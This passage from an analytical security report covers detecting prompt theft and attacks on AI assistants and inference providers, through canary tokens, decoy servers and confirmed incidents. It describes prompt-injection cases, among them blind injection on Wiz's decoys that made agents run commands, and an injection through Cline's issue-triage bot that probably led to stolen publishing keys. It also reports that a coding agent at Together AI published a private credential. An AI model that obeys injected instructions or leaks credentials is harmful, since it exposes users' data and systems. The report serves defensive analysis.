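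Extending the method to cover what the assistant reads would be valuable, but it would not have prevented the Copilot logging flaw. A tamper-evident log guarantees only that recorded entries stay unchanged. If the software never records the file name, the customer's log is incomplete, even if the proof that it is unaltered is mathematically sound. The same limit applies to OpenAI's log files, which the company describes as immutable.

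Whether an audit log is complete depends on which part of the system writes it. Microsoft has not explained the cause of its fault, but Copilot, or software close to it, seems to have compiled the list of files partly from the links in the answer. It would be safer for the storage service to log every file it sends to the assistant, along with the conversation's identifier, regardless of what the assistant then says about the file. If the assistant also kept its own list, any file that appeared in only one of the two would reveal a fault within hours, without a researcher having to find it by chance.

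The equivalent place to log exfiltration is the server that makes outgoing requests. Recording each request's full address and conversation identifier there would fill the largest gap in the comparison above. The address may contain stolen data, so the vendor would have to protect this log as carefully as the mailbox.

Vendors could technically also keep everything the assistant read. Suppose 1,000 employees each make 10 requests a day for 120 working days, and each request retrieves 20 passages of 2 kilobytes. That comes to 48 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the log would be a second copy of whatever employees found important enough to ask about, and an obvious target for the next attacker. Vendors could instead store a keyed fingerprint of each passage along with the document's version number. An investigator who still had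 that version could work out which passages the assistant had read, but someone who stole only the log would get no readable text.

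## Planted secrets, decoy systems and confirmed attacks

A canary token is a fake secret, such as a web address or access key, that exists in one place and has no legitimate use. Only a thief could know it, so if someone uses it, investigators can prove a theft without the vendor's logs. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put tokens in about two million prompts and found that intruders were stealing customers' requests from three companies that host AI models. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. The experiment tested the services behind AI products, not flaws in a specific assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT.

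### How a planted secret works

The owner creates a token and records where it is placed. If the token is a web address, the owner runs the server behind it and can see the time and network address of each visit. If it is a key to a cloud account, the cloud company can log every attempt to use it. A key is better evidence than a link because mail scanners, chat programs and AI tools often open links automatically, while a key is logged only when a person or program tries to sign in with it.

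Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes an early use of bait in an AI investigation. The security firm Permiso was investigating thieves who had used several organisations' Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts to run language models. AWS does not log prompts and answers by default, and none of the organisations had turned on full logging, so nobody could see what the thieves had done. Permiso then turned on logging in its own account and deliberately leaked a key to it on GitHub. Within minutes someone was using the key to run a sex-chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests to the models in two days.

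Permiso left its key in public, so the result showed what thieves do with a key but not that any service had leaked one. Dragos put its keys where only the services handling a request should have had access to them.

### Two million prompts with a secret in each

Many AI products send each request to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. A router often picks the provider and forwards the request. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that one request can pass through several routers. Each router can read the prompt and any keys in it, but the customer usually chooses only the first one.

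HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led the experiment to find out where requests go after they leave the customer. He published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the prompts contained unique web addresses, server names and AWS keys. The keys worked but opened only empty accounts with full logging. Each secret appeared in a single prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of it to that prompt and to the model, router and privacy setting involved.

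The team also mapped the routes its requests took. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. Dragos also made some requests slightly faulty, because each router wraps the error message it receives in one of its own, and the layers show which systems handled the request. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes it traced included a system it could not identify. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that one seller was inserting about 1,000 tokens of hidden text, several hundred words, into every prompt.

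### Theft at three hosting providers

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, and all of those requests went to the same provider. During a few short periods in late October, the intruder stole every request that Dragos sent to that provider.

Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying traffic as it entered the provider's system. KBY Technologies points out that the provider may apply its retention settings only after that point, in which case a customer's instruction not to store the prompt could not have protected it. Dragos has not confirmed the cause, but the keys cannot all have been stolen from records of the models' answers, because the rejected requests never received one.

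In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

In some cases the thief tested the keys within hours. The thief listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to switch on AI models and to create new users, who would still have had access if the owner cancelled the key. This produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS, all recorded in Dragos's logs. Secrets sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so Dragos believes a single attacker had broken into both.

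The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the intruders copied those too. The tokens cannot show how many of these requests they copied, or how many other providers had intruders who read prompts without using the keys.

### Resellers and retention settings

On an open marketplace for AI capacity, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, then logged and read the prompts they received. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that they needed only the standard logging function and exploited no vulnerability. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

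A customer could end up using this marketplace without choosing it. One of the stolen keys had gone to a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling anyone. The operator told Dragos that it has stopped doing this. Coordinated disclosure is of little use in a case like this because there is no defect for a vendor to patch and no CVE record to mark as exploited.

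Dragos also found signs that companies ignored retention settings. According to The Hacker News, an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in over half of the test prompts that its models received from July to October. It opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. Prompts sent to US companies that host the lab's models set off the same automated visits.

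Software may open a link while processing a request and then discard everything, so a visit alone doesn't show whether someone kept a copy, but its timing can. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. In another case, a large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. That provider may have kept only the link, as search engines do, not the whole prompt.

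Dragos warns that a leak looks exactly the same whether an intruder is reading a provider's logs or the provider is selling them, as 林 reports in *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰* (2026). 林 adds that Dragos did not establish whether the Chinese lab fetched the links deliberately or while crawling leaked records.

### How the providers and OpenRouter responded

OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, responded on November 22 with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), which announced that the company had dropped three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (each one provider's connection to a model), in some cases only as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting Dragos's method for its own checks, and an endpoint has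 to pass validation to get the label back.

Neither company has named the three providers it referred to, and it is unclear whether they are the same three. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* says OpenRouter dropped Together AI, Phala and Novita. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives a different list, apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that Together AI, Phala and Novita have published disclosures but does not link these to the removals.

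The disclosures describe three different faults. Together AI had kept samples of customers' prompts for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents then published, in a public code repository, a credential for the private store, and that an outsider downloaded the samples, including five planted credentials. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the intruder tested secrets found in the samples.

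Phala reported that an attacker had taken over a server that handled requests from OpenRouter on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8. Novita described a routing mistake, with no intruder, that had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service from May 28 to November 11. According to ENTER.CO, Atlas Cloud has voluntarily withdrawn its models while it completes security tests.

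Some of these dates match Dragos's findings. Phala's breach overlaps with the late-October thefts, and Together AI's latest main batch of samples is from July 14, around the start of the earliest breach. The dates are suggestive but aren't enough to identify the three providers.

The providers' own investigations also found exposure that the tokens could not have detected, because it happened before Dragos planted its first tokens in July. Together AI's samples go back to June 24, and Novita's misrouting goes back to May. A token can prove that a leak exists, but only the company that holds the records can work out when it began and whose data it included.

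### What a token proves, and what silence is worth

When someone uses a token, it has almost certainly leaked, because nobody guesses an AWS key by chance and no legitimate program has a reason to try it. Finding out who leaked it is harder, because every company along the route could read the prompt. Dragos could narrow this down by comparing routes. If keys sent to one provider through several routers all leak, and keys sent through the same routers to other providers don't, the provider is the likely source.

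An unused token does not prove that the prompt containing it was never stolen. The thief may have ignored the token, recognised it as bait, or kept it for later. A thief looking for source code or merger plans can take them from the prompt without using any credentials in it.

A large number of unused tokens sets an upper limit on how often prompts are stolen and their tokens then used. Let *q* be the chance that this happens to a given prompt. If the risks are independent, the chance that *n* tokens all stay unused is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At a *q* of 1 percent, 200 tokens would all stay unused about 13 percent of the time. If none of the 200 is used, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that *q* is below about 1.5 percent. The limit doesn't cover prompts that thieves read without using the tokens, which could be far more common. Independence is also doubtful, because the October thefts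 fell within a few short periods. A tester who sent all 200 tokens on another day would have missed them.

Employers could use the same method to watch a hosted assistant by planting keys in mailboxes and folders that it can read. Detection is less likely than in Dragos's experiment, where anyone who copied a request also copied the secret. If 100 of a company's 10,000 mailboxes contain keys and an attacker steals from 10 mailboxes, the chance that at least one of those 10 contains a key is about 10 percent. Putting a key in every mailbox solves that problem, but the injected instruction must still make the assistant retrieve the message with the key, which an instruction to find salary data probably would not do.

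An alarm from a mailbox token also wouldn't show how the thief got the token, since a stolen password or a dishonest administrator could cause the same alarm. The employer would have to check the audit log to see whether the assistant had read the message before the alarm. Those logs have gaps, but this search is much easier than looking for an unknown attack because the investigator already knows which message leaked and roughly when.

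### Decoy AI systems

A decoy system, or honeypot, is a computer that looks useful to an attacker but has no real users, so its owner can record everything that happens on it without reading anyone's private conversations. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on decoys running software that companies install to build or manage AI services. The software included LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, and LangChain and Flowise, which developers use to build agents.

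Some attackers used known flaws in LiteLLM. One flaw let them in with a meaningless one-character password. Another let them run commands on the server, which they used to install a cryptocurrency miner. CISA added the second flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. That flaw had a CVE number and administrators could act on it, two conditions for listing that many flaws in hosted assistants cannot meet.

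Other attackers tried what Wiz calls blind prompt injection, in which the attacker can't see the agent's answer. They sent text designed to make an agent run a command that would make the server look up a domain name they controlled. When they saw the lookup, they knew the agent had run the command. In successful sessions, these attackers also went on to install cryptocurrency software.

This is good evidence that criminals use prompt injection for profit and not just in demonstrations. The evidence is partly indirect, because Wiz did not capture the wording of the prompts. It inferred them from the commands that the agent software launched and from published examples of similar attacks. Another flaw that let an attacker run commands could leave some of the same traces. Wiz also does not give the number of attempts or attackers, so the study cannot show how common prompt injection was on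 its decoys.

Attackers who got into a decoy often looked for keys to AI services. On LiteLLM, they read the master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file. They also sent a harmless question to find out which company's model the server used, which would help them decide whether to steal the key or use the model at the owner's expense.

TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* describes a second decoy study, in which the security company GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, two network addresses probed exposed AI services tens of thousands of times, asking trivial questions to find out which models they could reach. TechRadar attributes that campaign to a malicious actor because the same servers had long been used to exploit vulnerabilities. But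 GreyNoise also noted that triggering a lookup or connection to one's own server is a standard research technique, and it suspected "grey-hat operations", run by people who test systems without permission but may not intend harm, which shows how hard it is to infer intent from the behaviour a decoy records.

The decoys were servers that anyone could find by scanning the internet, and they mostly offered computing power and keys. An attacker who targets a hosted assistant, as in EchoLeak, has to get hostile text to a particular user's assistant, and the aim is to steal that user's mail. The studies therefore show that attackers are able and willing to use prompt injection, but they can't be used to estimate how often Copilot or ChatGPT is attacked this way. Only the vendor could run an equivalent test at scale, for example by creating decoy accounts with invented mail and logging everything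 the assistant does in them.

### Confirmed attacks on real customers

The largest confirmed theft involving an AI assistant came through Drift, a sales chatbot run by Salesloft. Trend Micro's *Domino Effect* reports that attackers got into one of Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025 and obtained an access token. In August they used it to enter Salesloft's Drift account, and from there they reached customer databases that businesses kept at Salesforce and had connected to the chatbot. Between August 8 and 18 they took data from an estimated 700 or more organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

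The attackers used the permissions that customers had given the chatbot, so they didn't have to trick it. Trend Micro explains that the attackers' requests looked legitimate because an AI assistant is supposed to read large amounts of data. Sophos (2026) likewise traces the Salesforce break-ins to the chatbot's access tokens.

There was still evidence on the customers' side of the connection. Okta, which manages sign-ins for other companies, had restricted its token to approved network addresses. When the attackers tried the token from their own servers, the restriction blocked them, and Okta could report the failed attempt. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer, but its token apparently still worked, and the attackers used it.

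The February 2026 attack on Cline, a coding assistant, is closer to the flaws that researchers demonstrate. Cline's developers used a language-model bot to sort problem reports from the public. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, published an explanation of how a prompt injection in one of these reports could let an attacker go through the bot to get the keys for releasing new versions of Cline. Days later, someone used a stolen publishing key to release a tampered version of the command-line program that also installed a separate AI agent on users' computers. Given the order of events, the key was probably stolen through the bot. But anyone could confirm the tampering without a record of what the bot had read, by comparing the release in the public package registry with Cline's own code.

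Comment and Control, the researchers' test of three GitHub agents, also used a stranger's text to reach a project's keys. Cline's case shows that publishing a flaw can be dangerous before the vendor has finished containing it. It also shows that replacing keys matters as much as changing the bot, because a stolen key keeps working after the vendor has removed the prompt injection.

An attack on Cursor, another coding assistant, began with its conversation records. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Fireworks AI, an inference provider, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. An attacker used the key to copy recorded coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some sessions contained credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01 percent of customers. The copied credentials gave access to some of Cursor's internal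 tools.

On October 29, 2026, the attacker put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to install a backdoor on their computers. The stolen data did not include sessions in Cursor's Privacy Mode. The stored conversations were useful to the attacker because people and coding agents put live keys in prompts, which is also why Dragos's bait worked.

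Two attacks in November reached the servers that run models. The AI company NEAR AI reported on November 9 that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and opened the chat history of 18 agents. On November 8, the intruder could also have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in a confidential mode that uses special hardware to hide data from the operator. The hardware did not prevent this because the intruder was running code inside the protected area.

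NEAR AI's statement is more informative than the usual "no evidence of exploitation". It distinguishes between what the intruder took, what the intruder could have seen, and stored private chats, which NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder had accessed. Readers can judge each claim separately and see which users have most reason to worry.

Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that for about 53 hours, an intruder replaced a model the company hosted with a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests. On one standard test, the original refused 98 of 100 prompts and the replacement refused one. General ability was unchanged, so customers would have had trouble noticing the swap from ordinary answers. The company found no evidence that anyone had recorded prompts or answers. It gave the start and end of the swap to the minute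 and contacted every affected customer.

In OpenAI's best-known confirmed data theft of the period, an intruder exported names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that Mixpanel, which measured traffic on OpenAI's site for developers, discovered the intruder in its systems on November 9, 2025. Mixpanel knew exactly which dataset was stolen and gave OpenAI a copy on November 25.

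| Case | How the attacker got in | What the attacker reached | Evidence outside the assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen access token | Customer databases | Attempted and successful use of the token at customers |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Break-in at a supplier | OpenAI developers' account details | Exported dataset |
| Cline, 2026 | Stolen publishing key, probably through prompt injection | Users' computers | Tampered release in a public registry |
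| Together AI, 2026 | Credential published by a coding agent | Stored prompt samples | Planted keys among the samples |
| Cursor, 2026 | Key exposed by a supplier | Recorded sessions, then users' computers | Tampered extension in the marketplace |
| NEAR AI, 2026 | Flaw in model-serving software | Chat histories and possibly live requests | Traces on the compromised server |
| Prime Intellect, 2026 | Not published | The hosted model | Replaced model on the server |

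### Where attacks happen and where people can see them

Prompt injection probably played a part in only one of these seven cases, where it led to the theft of a key. None resembles EchoLeak or SearchLeak, in which hostile text makes a hosted assistant send out a user's mail. Either attackers prefer other methods, or thefts of that kind are hard to detect.

The number of known cases depends on both how often attacks happen and how often someone notices them. As an invented example, suppose attackers use stolen keys and prompt injection equally often, but victims detect half of the key thefts and 2 percent of the injections. Known key thefts would then outnumber known injections 25 to 1, even though the two attacks were equally common.

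Dragos's results support the view that the number of confirmed breaches depends heavily on how well anyone can detect them. Intruders had been inside the three hosting providers since as early as July, and the providers learned of it only because an outsider had planted secrets in the traffic. A count of confirmed breaches at inference providers in early autumn would have missed all three. The reports from NEAR AI, Prime Intellect, Phala and Together AI then appeared within two weeks of one another. The cluster may partly reflect a real rise in attacks, but the publicity and Dragos's warnings also gave companies a reason to look.

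Wiz's decoys support the same conclusion. Wiz recorded every command on them and found real attackers using prompt injection within 90 days. Hosted assistants have much less independent monitoring, and a successful injection leaves records that look like an employee's normal work. Sophos has also seen criminals claim on underground forums that they take AI prompts and generated data during other attacks. Criminals exaggerate, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the theft of Cursor's session records shows the claim is plausible.

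Attackers also have good reasons to prefer stolen keys to prompt injection. Access stolen in one breach at Drift opened the data of more than 700 organisations, whereas an EchoLeak email would have had to get past a filter to reach one employee's files. Keys are also more reliable, because a model may ignore an injected instruction. The attackers who did use prompt injection on Wiz's decoys wanted computing power they could turn into money rather than someone's correspondence.

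If criminals were using hosted assistants to steal credentials on a large scale, some of those credentials would probably have been used by now, and victims or cloud companies would have traced a few of the thefts back to the assistants. The lack of such cases is modest evidence against mass credential theft through Copilot or ChatGPT. It is very weak evidence against espionage, because a spy who used one email to obtain a company's negotiating position would have no key to test and nothing to publish, and the victim would have no reason to suspect the assistant.
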